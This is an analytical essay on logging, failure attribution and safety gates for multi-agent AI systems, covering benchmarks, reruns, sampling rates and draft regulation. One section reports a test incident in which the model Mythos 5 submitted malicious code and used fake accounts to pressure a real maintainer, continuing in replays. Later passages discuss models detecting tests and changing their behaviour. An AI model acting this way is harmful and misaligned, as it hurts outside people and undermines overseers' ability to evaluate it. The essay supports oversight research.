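Who&When contains 184 failed runs. Each step in its logs is one agent's output, and the logs omit the agents' inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, a comparable model in the original tests identified the right agent in 51 to 54 percent of cases, but the right step in only about 13 percent.

Scores have risen considerably since. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to recent models and simply asked for the decisive step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, a system that turns a log into a graph of subtasks, agents and data dependencies and works backwards through it. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model for attribution and tested it on another collection of logs, TracerTraj.

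| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, short (average 9 steps) | 65% | 52% |
| Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, short | 67% | 51% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, short | 77% | 52% |
| Opus 4.8, asked directly | Who&When, long (average 29 steps) | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, long | 82% | 36% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, long | 78% | 29% |
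| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81% | 63% |

Random guessing would find the right step roughly one time in nine in the short logs and one time in 29 in the long ones, so these methods do much better than chance. Small differences between them mean little, though. Judging from the percentages, Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only 28 long logs, in which case Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single log. TracerTraj, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro without special training found the right step in 33 percent of cases, may also be easier or harder than Who&When.

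Papers on two other methods report progress on Who&When. Liao and colleagues' system, EMFA, traces errors back from the visible failure, selects up to four candidate steps, and asks a language model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. It beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on the long logs and 4.40 on the short ones. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that outperformed their strongest baselines by 10.35 and 4.76 points and took about 0.6 seconds per short log.

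Neither method reruns the agent. The experts who labeled the benchmark judged which step was decisive by reading the logs, also without reruns. Experts labeled TraceElephant too, and before they discussed uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The methods' scores therefore measure how well they match expert opinion, and a method that disagrees with a label may occasionally be right about the cause.

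Models may also contain information about the decisive step that doesn't appear in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the right step in 48 percent of the short logs, while the best method of asking the model found it in 14 percent. A classifier can do well partly by learning where in a log the labelled errors tend to be, so this result does not establish that the model had identified the cause.

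### What missing inputs cost

TraceElephant provides the nearest thing to a direct measurement of what missing detail costs. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded both what each agent received at every step and what it produced. They then removed parts of the logs and had an AI agent search for the decisive step:

| What the log contains | Right agent | Right step |
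|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task setup or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Compared with outputs alone, full logs raised step accuracy by 76 percent and agent accuracy by 22 percent. Inputs matter because an agent can make a sensible decision based on bad information. In the purchasing example, a log of outputs shows that the sender asked for the order to be held, but not whether the sender could see the price list. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone.

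The models they compared date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. In both studies, the searcher was also usually given the correct answer to the task or some other reference for success. Without that reference, step accuracy on full logs in Chen and colleagues' study fell from 30 to 26 percent. An overseer investigating an unusual incident may not know what the agent should have done.

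These logs kept every step, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of k. Part of the effect of dropping steps can be calculated. If a record keeps every kth step and the decisive step is equally likely to be anywhere in the run, the record contains it in about one run in k. In the other runs, the overseer can at best narrow it down to a gap of k − 1 unrecorded steps. If the record instead batches k steps into each entry, the overseer may find the right entry and still have to guess which step was decisive.

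### Why the right agent is easier to find

Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 percent of the long logs but the right step in only 36 percent. Qwen 7B, asked directly, named the right agent in 46 percent of them and the right step in none.

A prediction can have the wrong step but the right agent. If the responsible agent took 12 of the 29 steps in a log, choosing any of those 12 gets the agent right, but only one of them is the decisive step. Some agents are also more likely to fail than others. In Chen and colleagues' three systems, around half the failures or more came from agents that interacted with the outside world, for instance by browsing the web or editing code. A program that always chose those agents would get the agent right in many cases without reading the log.

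Errors also become easier to see as they spread. The decisive step may be a slightly wrong plan, while the obvious failure is a search twenty steps later that returns nothing. For Magentic-One, one of the three systems, attribution found the right step in 8 percent of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, 19 percent when it was in the middle third, and 52 percent when it was in the last third. If an agent repeats a mistake, blaming any instance of it identifies the right agent, but only the first instance counts as the right step.

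Agent accuracy is useless to an overseer with a single agent because only one agent could be at fault. Chen and colleagues apply their benchmark to single-agent systems by treating functions such as planning and tool use as separate components.

### Rerunning from a saved state

An overseer who suspects a step can test it by intervening:

1. Restore the agent's prompt, its files and anything else it depends on to their state just before the step.
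2. Change that one step, for instance by correcting the note to "up 3 percent".
3. Let the agents continue and record the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, and rerun equally often without the change.

The unchanged reruns are needed because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. If they wrongly hold the order in 18 of 20 unchanged reruns but only 2 of 20 corrected ones, the note made a large difference. If they hold it in only 3 of the 20 unchanged reruns, the note usually does no harm, and the original failure also depended on something that happened later.

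When Chen and colleagues added reruns to their attribution method, step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent and agent accuracy from 65.9 to 66.7 percent. The method first picked candidate steps by reading the log, then checked them with reruns. The reruns can therefore eliminate a wrong candidate, but they can't find a decisive step that wasn't among the candidates.

With enough saved states, an overseer can also search without a suspect. This means rerunning from different points without changing anything and watching how the chance of failure grows:

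| Rerun from | Share of reruns that fail (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Before step 2 | 15% |
| After step 2 | 60% |
| After step 3 | 95% |

Here, the writer's error makes failure much more likely, and the checker's approval makes it almost certain. The figures show what each agent contributed, which is more informative than naming a single decisive step under either definition.

If the chance of failure jumps once in a 200-step run and then stays high, the overseer can find the jump by binary search, testing about eight states. At 20 reruns per state, that takes 160 reruns instead of 4,000. If states are saved every k steps, the search can only narrow the jump to an interval of k steps. To narrow it further, the overseer has to restore the state at the start of that interval and repeat the logged actions one by one. This works only if the log contains those actions and the environment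 responds as it did before.

### When a log is enough

Reruns are expensive, so it helps to know when we can answer a question from the log alone. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this for organisations that want to change an agent already in use. In its main example, a second model called the monitor scores the risk of each action before it runs, and the organisation wants to add a gate that blocks actions with high scores. A *stopping gate* ends the run, while a *retry gate* refuses the action and lets the agent try something else. The existing logs come from a period when every action went through.

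The paper illustrates the problem with a run of four steps, numbered from 0, and a stopping gate that acts on scores above 0.94:

| Step | Monitor's score | If the harm happened at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | The gate would have been too late |
| 1 | 0.20 | The gate would have been too late |
| 2 | 0.97 | The gate would have prevented it |
| 3 | 0.30 | The gate would have prevented it |

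A log that records only that the run was harmful cannot show whether the gate would have helped.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general condition for when a log is sufficient to determine outcomes under a new rule. They replay each logged run up to the first point where the rule would have changed what happened. If there is no such point, the outcome stays as logged. If the rule would have ended the run, the outcome is the harm and cost up to that point, and the run counts as a failed task. If the agent would have carried on after a refusal, the outcome is unresolved. The log is sufficient for the first two kinds of run exactly when any two runs that look the same in the log have the same replayed outcome. If two such runs have different replayed outcomes, collecting more runs of the same kind does not help.

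The proof assumes that the gate follows a known rule, that nothing else about the system changes, and that the agent does not know about the gate.

An overseer can use this to check whether a coarse record is good enough for a particular question. In the example, the log could leave out the text of every action, and even the exact step of the harm, as long as it recorded whether the harm came before step 2. If the organisation considered a threshold of 0.15, the gate would act at step 1, so the log would have to distinguish harm at step 0 from harm at step 1.

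Zhao and colleagues measured how much leaving the timing of harm out of a log weakens the safety guarantee it can support. They ran coding agents on isolated test computers and counted a run as harmful if the agent broke a rule, for example by accessing the network. From 300 logged runs with harm recorded at each step, they could certify that a stopping gate would leave at most 6.4 percent of runs harmful. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9 percent. With a larger log, the limits were 5.1 percent with timing and 11.1 percent without it. With a stronger agent, they were 25.3 and 35.3 percent. Each comparison used the same gate and the same agent behaviour, so the entire difference came from the missing timing.

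Missing information can sometimes be recovered. In a simulated airline booking system, the agent's logged actions completely determined the state of the database, so Zhao and colleagues were able to recover the timing in all 1,200 runs by running their harm checker on those actions.

### When the log cannot decide

Retry gates are harder to assess because the agent continues after a refusal, and the logged runs contain no refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates using a log of 7,200 runs. They decided in advance to approve a gate if they could be confident that at most 25 percent of runs would be harmful and at least 37 percent would succeed.

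| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would block an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful runs, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harmful runs, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harmful runs with the gate in live use | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | Undecided | Undecided |
| Decision with reruns, and from live use | Reject | Approve |

The low end of each range assumes the agent gives up after every refusal, and the high end assumes it breaks a rule whenever it gets another chance. Nothing in the log rules out either possibility, and both ranges include the 25 percent limit.

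The researchers had saved the state of the test computer before risky-looking actions. For each run that a gate would have blocked, they restored that state, refused the action and let the agent continue. With gate 2, the calculation was:

```
never blocked:            4,271 runs, of which 387 harmful
blocked at the last step:    92 runs, of which  23 harmful
blocked earlier, rerun:   2,837 runs, of which 730 harmful

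(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 15.8 percent
```

The reruns needed half as many agent calls as the smallest live test that would have reached both decisions reliably. This comparison assumes that the log already exists, and the researchers calculated the live test's size afterwards. Treating each refusal as the end of the run would have needed even fewer calls, but it gave 24.5 percent for gate 1 and would have led them to approve a gate that failed in live use.

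An overseer who does not yet know a gate's threshold can still limit how many states to save. Zhao and colleagues prove that the states worth saving are those before a step that scores higher than every earlier step in the run. In the four-step example, these are the states before steps 0, 1 and 2. The state before step 3 is unnecessary because any threshold low enough to block that step, which scores 0.30, would already have blocked the earlier step that scored 0.97.

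### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

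The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the test, so someone reading the log might reasonably have concluded that this mistaken belief caused the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with different information.

They started from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced the model's history with a summary, as Codex does when a prompt grows too long, and edited the summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They made between 0 and 16 edits, such as adding that the account existed long before the exercise. They reran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, for 225 reruns per model. A simulator supplied the replies to the model's actions, so nothing reached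 the internet.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun with all 16 edits, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they asked the model about the situation separately, it took only about four edits for it to answer more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. The edits therefore changed its answers but not its behaviour. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" did change its behaviour, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

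Correcting the information about the maintainer at this late stage was not enough to prevent the attack. The attack may even have partly produced the belief that the maintainer was simulated. The model stated this belief more often as it continued, although a second model judged that the new evidence pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence about its origin in training is indirect.

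The replay does not show which earlier step led the model towards the attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 original test runs (about 21 percent). When rerun from the later starting point, it almost always continued. Something between the start of a run and that point probably made the attack much more likely, and rerunning from several states in between could help to find it. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the nine runs included less serious actions and took place on the real internet.

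The starting point was also a coarse record, because it used a summary in place of the model's full history. The original summary called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced this with neutral wording in all their experiments. The attack still continued, so the misleading word was not necessary for it at that stage.

### Where reruns can mislead

A few reruns leave a lot of uncertainty. Three attacks in 25 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. An overseer who runs the model directly can remove some of the randomness by fixing the random seeds and the way the server processes requests. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the same model reproduced all 99 logged runs, while a new model reproduced none. Exact reproduction helps with debugging, but it shows only one of the ways the run could have gone.

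Restoring a state can also go wrong. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a second agent took over the first agent's workspace. The second agent's actions were harmful in 11.5 percent of real handovers and about 12 percent of reruns from the restored workspace, but 17.8 percent of runs from a clean workspace. The researchers checked only that the files matched, so differences in memory or running programs could have gone unnoticed. In all four of their comparisons for retry gates, the rate of harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher in live use than predicted from the reruns.

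Errors of that size rarely matter if the decision is not close. They affect only the runs that needed rerunning, which were about 39 percent of all runs for gate 2. The gate's estimated harm rate was 9.2 points below the limit, so the restored runs would have had to understate harm by about 23 points (9.2 divided by 0.39) for an unsafe gate to appear safe. Restoration is harder when an agent has acted on the outside world. Nobody can return a supplier or a software maintainer to the moment before an email arrived, so the only option is to simulate their responses.

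A model may notice that it is in a simulation and behave worse than in live use because it believes nothing is real, or better because it suspects a test of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, and in 89 percent of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for a similar reason. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replay, but the researchers could not tell how much of this was due to better alignment and how much to the model suspecting a test.

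Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 percent of the simulated scenarios. When asked afterwards, however, it identified them as tests of alignment 45 percent of the time. Even an ordinary safeguard can affect a rerun if the agent knows about it. When Zhao and colleagues announced a stopping gate in the agent's instructions, the gate ended 45 percent of runs, up 7 percentage points.

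## Choosing what to record and how often

An overseer needs logs to work out what an agent caused and saved states to rerun it. The decision to keep both has to be made before anything goes wrong, and an overseer setting up a new agent can still make it. Recording everything takes up storage, slows the agent a little and may collect private information, so the overseer also has to decide how much is enough.

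### Is there a minimum rate?

Engineers who sample sound or radio signals have a minimum sampling rate, the Nyquist rate, below which aliasing can occur. Butler and colleagues considered whether causal discovery might have a similar minimum. They simulated a series x that changes smoothly and at random, and a series y that follows x about 50 samples later, with noise added (80 parts signal to 20 parts noise).

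They tried to detect x's influence on y with two versions of Granger's test and with transfer entropy. Each method uses a fixed number of past entries, called the *window*. The Granger tests could not reliably detect the influence when the window was shorter than 50 entries. Transfer entropy detected it only when the window matched the delay.

Next they fixed the window at five entries and thinned the record by keeping every kth sample. A delay of 50 samples then becomes 50/k entries, which fits in the window when k is between about 10 and 50. At k = 5, the cause lies ten entries before its effect, outside the window. At k = 100, the cause and its effect can both fall between two entries. The Granger test worked best roughly within the expected range, so it can fail when a record is too fine as well as when it is too coarse.

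The failure at small k comes from the analysis rather than the record, so an overseer who has every sample can fix it by widening the window or dropping entries until the delay fits. An overseer who recorded at k = 100 doesn't have that choice. A wider window needs more data, however. With ten series and a window of 50 entries, a Granger test has to estimate 500 coefficients for each series it predicts, and many agent runs are too short for that. Too wide a window can also weaken the estimated influence. Butler and colleagues describe a study of two brain regions, recorded every millisecond, in which the delay was probably about 8 milliseconds. The estimated influence was strongest with a window near 8 entries, and weaker with much shorter or much longer ones.

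This suggests a rule of thumb. If the delays between causes and effects range from d_min to d_max steps, and the window holds Q entries, the overseer needs:

```
k ≤ d_min    and    Q × k ≥ d_max
```

The purchasing agent's messages follow its notes by one step, so k has to be 1. If the agent also schedules jobs that run an hour later, the window has to reach back 720 entries at five seconds per step. It would be easier to analyse the complete record for fast influences and a thinned copy for slow ones. The rule assumes that the overseer knows the delays, but Butler and colleagues point out that this is often not the case. It also covers only whether a test can detect an influence, not whether that influence is direct.

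Butler and colleagues also tried several newer machine-learning methods, both when x caused y and when the two were independent. The window and k strongly affected the graphs these methods produced, and the best settings differed between methods, so an overseer can't pick a single rate that suits every tool.

They conclude that nobody has yet established a causal version of the Nyquist rate. One approach would be to treat an influence as a filter, which passes some frequencies from cause to effect and blocks others. If the filter blocks everything above a certain frequency, that frequency sets a minimum sampling rate. But some filters pass all the high frequencies, so they give no upper limit. An agent that reacts to sudden price jumps but ignores gradual rises would behave somewhat like this. Sampling below the Nyquist rate may also distort a signal without harming the causal conclusions,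 so even where such a rate exists, it might be higher than necessary.

Without a theorem, an overseer can look for an adequate rate by experiment:

1. Record some typical runs in full and analyse them.
2. Delete entries to imitate k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and repeat the analysis each time.
3. Choose the largest k for which the answer stays the same at that k and at every smaller one.

The last condition matters because the right graph can disappear at k = 2 and return at k = 4, as it did in the loop of messages, replies and pages. The overseer should also try every starting point, since keeping every third step of the purchasing agent's routine leaves only pages, only notes or only messages, depending on which step is kept first. The result applies to one question about one agent, and it may change when the developer updates the model.

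### How short a time bin has to be

Some overseers need only the order of events, and have to get it from rounded timestamps. Two steps in different time bins have a known order, but two steps in the same bin do not. Suppose steps arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate λ, and each bin lasts Δ. The average number of steps per bin is then λΔ. A bin is empty with probability e^(−λΔ) and holds exactly one step with probability λΔe^(−λΔ). Among the bins that hold anything, the share with two or more steps is therefore:

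```
1 - λΔ e^(-λΔ) / (1 - e^(-λΔ))
```

For an agent that makes five calls a minute, this gives:

| Average calls per bin (λΔ) | Bin length | Occupied bins with two or more calls | Calls that share a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.24 seconds | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 seconds | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6 seconds | 23% | 39% |
| 1 | 12 seconds | 42% | 63% |
| 5 | 1 minute | 97% | 99% |

So bins must be about 1.2 seconds long, a tenth of the average gap between calls, if at most one occupied bin in twenty may be ambiguous. The last column, which equals 1 − e^(−λΔ), is more useful for investigating a particular call. Its values are higher than those in the column before it because crowded bins each hold more calls.

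Agents tend to work in bursts, which makes more bins ambiguous. Suppose the agent still averages five calls a minute, but makes them all in a tenth of the time, at 50 a minute. During a burst, it then averages one call per 1.2-second bin, and 42 percent of the occupied bins are ambiguous instead of 5 percent. To get back to 5 percent, the overseer would need bins of 0.12 seconds. Even very short bins may not separate parallel calls, because the program can start several at once. An agent that made one call exactly every 12 seconds would be much easier to follow, since no bin shorter than 12 seconds could hold two of its calls.

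If one program writes the log, it can avoid this problem by numbering the entries in sequence. The numbers give the order in which events reached the program, however close together they were. The bin formula is mainly useful for judging logs without such numbers, or for combining logs from several machines.

### Which steps to keep

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, lists four patterns of recording: continuous (such as a stream of measurements), scheduled (such as periodic health checks), event-driven (for example, when a program logs each error) and conditional (for example, when a score crosses a threshold). The choice of pattern matters a great deal for causal questions, even between designs that store the same amount of data.

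Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs of 30 steps each. Ten of the runs end in an incident, and in each of those the cause is a chain of three consecutive steps, such as reading a false price, noting it and cancelling an order. The overseer has room for a tenth of the 30,000 steps:

| Design | Steps stored | Incidents with the whole chain on record, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth step | 3,000 | 0 |
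| Each step with probability 10% | about 3,000 | 0.01 |
| Each run with probability 10%, complete | about 3,000 | 1 |
| All ten incident runs and 90 others, complete | 3,000 | 10 |

The second design preserves a given three-step chain with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The third preserves it 10 percent of the time, because a single decision covers all the steps, and would do the same for a chain of twenty steps.

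Recording at fixed intervals or at random steps is useful for some purposes, but neither suits questions about what led to what. A fixed interval gives a constant k, which most of the theory requires, and it works for quantities that persist between steps, such as the contents of a file. Random steps are good for counting. An overseer estimating how often the agent reads web pages would usually get a more precise answer from 3,000 scattered steps than from 100 whole runs, because steps from the same run tend to resemble each other.

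If three agents work on each job and each independently records a tenth of the jobs, only 0.1 percent of jobs will be recorded in full. The first agent should therefore decide whether to record a job and pass that decision on with the job's identifier. Engineers who trace web services call this head sampling because the decision comes at the start.

Event-driven and conditional logging use storage more selectively but may start recording too late. A trigger that fires when the agent cancels an order will capture the cancellation and miss the false price that led to it. Triggers can also miss omissions. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard from May 2026, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. For the purchasing agent, this could be a missing approval before an order. A recorder can log the missing approval only if someone has specified when to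 expect one.

### Deciding after the fact

The last design in the table requires the overseer to record every run in full, hold the records temporarily, and decide which to keep once the outcome is known. Engineers call this tail sampling. Cars have used the same idea for years. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, a car's recorder holds recent data in temporary memory and usually saves it permanently only after a sufficiently severe event, such as one that sets off an air bag.

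The temporary store has to reach back far enough to include the cause. The US rules originally required five seconds of data from before a crash. NHTSA commissioned a study from Virginia Tech, which found that this was often too short. The record missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of crashes at intersections and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. To find out how much was needed, the researchers turned to recordings of ordinary driving:

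| Situation | Seconds needed to cover half of cases | Seconds needed to cover 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crash | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| Intersection | 12.6–15.1 | 16.0–18.6 |
| Leaving the road | 3.2 | 6.0 |

NHTSA settled on 20 seconds. An overseer could do the same by measuring how long before an incident the relevant steps usually begin. Old logs may start too late to show this, so the overseer would need complete recordings of some ordinary runs, as the researchers did.

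Agents probably need much longer stores than cars. To cover the instruction saved on Monday and followed on Thursday, a store would have to hold three days of work, or 21,600 calls at five calls a minute. At 10 kilobytes per call, that takes about 216 megabytes, which is a small amount of storage. Recording every system call for three days would take far more space, so the methods that shrink a log without changing its links would be useful in that case.

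The design depends on somebody noticing the incident before the store is overwritten. It also needs ordinary runs for comparison. Suppose nine of the ten incident runs included a visit to a certain supplier's page, and so did 81 of the 90 ordinary runs that were kept. The rate is 90 percent in both groups, but an overseer who had kept only the incident runs might have blamed the page. The log should also include each run's probability of being kept. Here the overseer kept one in eleven of the 990 ordinary runs, so each of those counts eleven times in an estimate for all 1,000 runs.

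### Adding a slower record

Sometimes the overseer cannot record any faster, perhaps because a vendor's software logs only every fourth step. *Causal Learning through Deliberate Undersampling* (Solovyeva, Danks and colleagues, 2023) showed that a second, even slower record can then help. In its example, 11 possible true graphs fit the measured graph at k = 4, but only 3 of them also fit the measured graph at k = 5.

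The two sampling factors should have no common divisor greater than 1, as with uneven gaps between snapshots. The two records can cover different periods if the agent's behaviour has not changed, so an old log may be worth combining with a new one.

The two purchasing agents from earlier show why this works. At k = 2, any influence between them returns to its source, but at k = 3 it would end up at the other agent. A record of every third step would therefore have arrows between the agents if and only if they respond to each other.

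Adding a slower record does not always rule out more candidates. For the page, note and message with self-influence, the measured graph stops changing at k = 3, so also recording every fourth or fifth step would leave the overseer with the same two candidates.

Solovyeva and colleagues tested how large the gain tends to be on 15,000 random graphs of five to nine variables. Each graph had a loop through all its variables and up to 30 extra arrows, and they used only graphs whose measured versions do not cycle as k grows. At each k they tested, they counted the candidate true graphs that fit the record, then those that also fit a record at k + 1. When the second record helped, it usually cut the number of candidates by a factor of up to 100, and in a few cases by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They call such gains "quite common" but give no overall percentage. The gains occurred mostly when the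 true graph had few arrows and its measured graph kept changing up to a high k.

Their count of helpful cases is a lower bound, since they tried only k + 1 as the second rate. But they calculated the measured graphs directly from the true ones, and graphs estimated from real logs would contain errors. They also have no test an overseer could use to predict whether a slower record will help. If faster recording is possible, it is nearly always the better choice.

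### What European law and draft standards require

The main legal duty to log AI systems is in Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. The article does not set a recording rate or mention the order of events or the links between them.

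It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs of this use must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log could meet this minimum without recording any of the steps between the input and the match.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason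 for the delay. A purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Providers must also keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, according to the text of the Act in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. That is long enough for most of the delays discussed here, but keeping a log does not add detail that was never recorded.

Two draft standards go further. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to log relevant inputs and outputs at a frequency that is "technically feasible" and allows them to manage the risk. It doesn't specify a frequency, but the documentation must recommend one and justify the accuracy of any timestamps. Where feasible, entries should be in the same order as the events. Logs must also make it possible to trace connections between events when this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically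 feasible. That requirement is probably more valuable for attribution than a fixed rate would be.

The draft suggests, as one example, logging more often during a cyberattack. This gives more detail once the attack has been noticed, but the start of the attack will already have been recorded coarsely. Also, when k falls from 10 to 1, the measured graph may gain and lose arrows even if the agent behaves exactly as before, and an overseer could mistake this change for an effect of the attack. Keeping a full temporary record avoids both problems.

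The CEN draft is meant to support Article 12 directly. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs enough of how the system functioned to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Its requirements also depend on the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, for instance, the provider has to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. In June 2026, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its last draft stage and the European one was out for comment, so the wording may still change.

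### A rule that sets a rate

In its rule for cars, the US regulator NHTSA extended the recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. Both changes apply to seven quantities, including speed, accelerator, brake and steering, although some of these are covered only if the recorder already records them. Each recorded quantity goes from about 10 readings per crash to about 200.

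The higher rate is meant to make causes easier to infer. NHTSA expects it to clarify the order of the driver's actions, reduce uncertainty about their relative timing, and help identify drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres between readings at the old rate and about 3 metres at the new one. If a driver hits the accelerator and then the brake within half a second, the old record might show only one of them, or neither.

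The rule applies only to cars that have a recorder, though NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year do. Manufacturers also objected to the timetable, because recording more data requires more memory and more reserve power to save it when a crash cuts off the battery. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the start from September 2027 to September 2028, when a quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply. All of them must comply from September 2031. A road safety group opposed the delay, arguing that the change needs only minor software updates and a little more memory.

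A recording rate fixed in seconds would work less well for agents than for cars. Cars and drivers have fairly similar reaction times, so a study of a few kinds of crash could support one rule for nearly all vehicles. The same agent can run several times faster with one model than with another, so a fixed rate would give a different k for each model. A rule could instead require one entry for every tool call and every handoff between agents, numbered in sequence and linked to the model call that produced it. The recording rate would then change with the agent's speed.

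### From the question to the recording design

1. Write down the question. "Do supplier pages usually affect the agent's messages?" calls for many comparable runs. "Why did it cancel this order?" calls for a complete record of one run.
2. Choose the step. It should be the smallest action that could change the answer, such as a tool call for a question about decisions, or a network connection for a question about leaked data.
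3. Imagine two runs with different answers, and make sure that they would look different in the log. This is the condition that Zhao and colleagues proved for safety gates, and it often shows that one extra field is worth more than a higher rate.
4. Record inputs as well as outputs, and give each entry a running number, the identifier of its job and a link to the model call that led to it. Do this before paying for finer timestamps.
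5. List the shortest and longest delays between causes and effects. The shortest limits k, and the longest determines how far back the temporary store has to reach.
6. Record whole runs, and decide afterwards which to keep. Keep all the incidents and a random share of the ordinary runs, and note what that share was.
7. For anything that the log does not cover step by step, such as files or permissions, take snapshots at random times and store the step count with each one. If a change that lasts one step could do serious harm, log every change instead.
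8. If reruns may be necessary, save states that the system can restore, at least before risky actions.
9. If storage is short, remove duplicates from a full record before dropping any steps. If steps have to go, store the value of k and whether the record is subsampled or batched.
10. Test the design on a few fully recorded runs in which the overseer already knows the cause, for example because somebody planted a false price. Reduce those records as planned and give them to a person who does not know the answer. If that person cannot find the cause, change the design before the agent starts real work.
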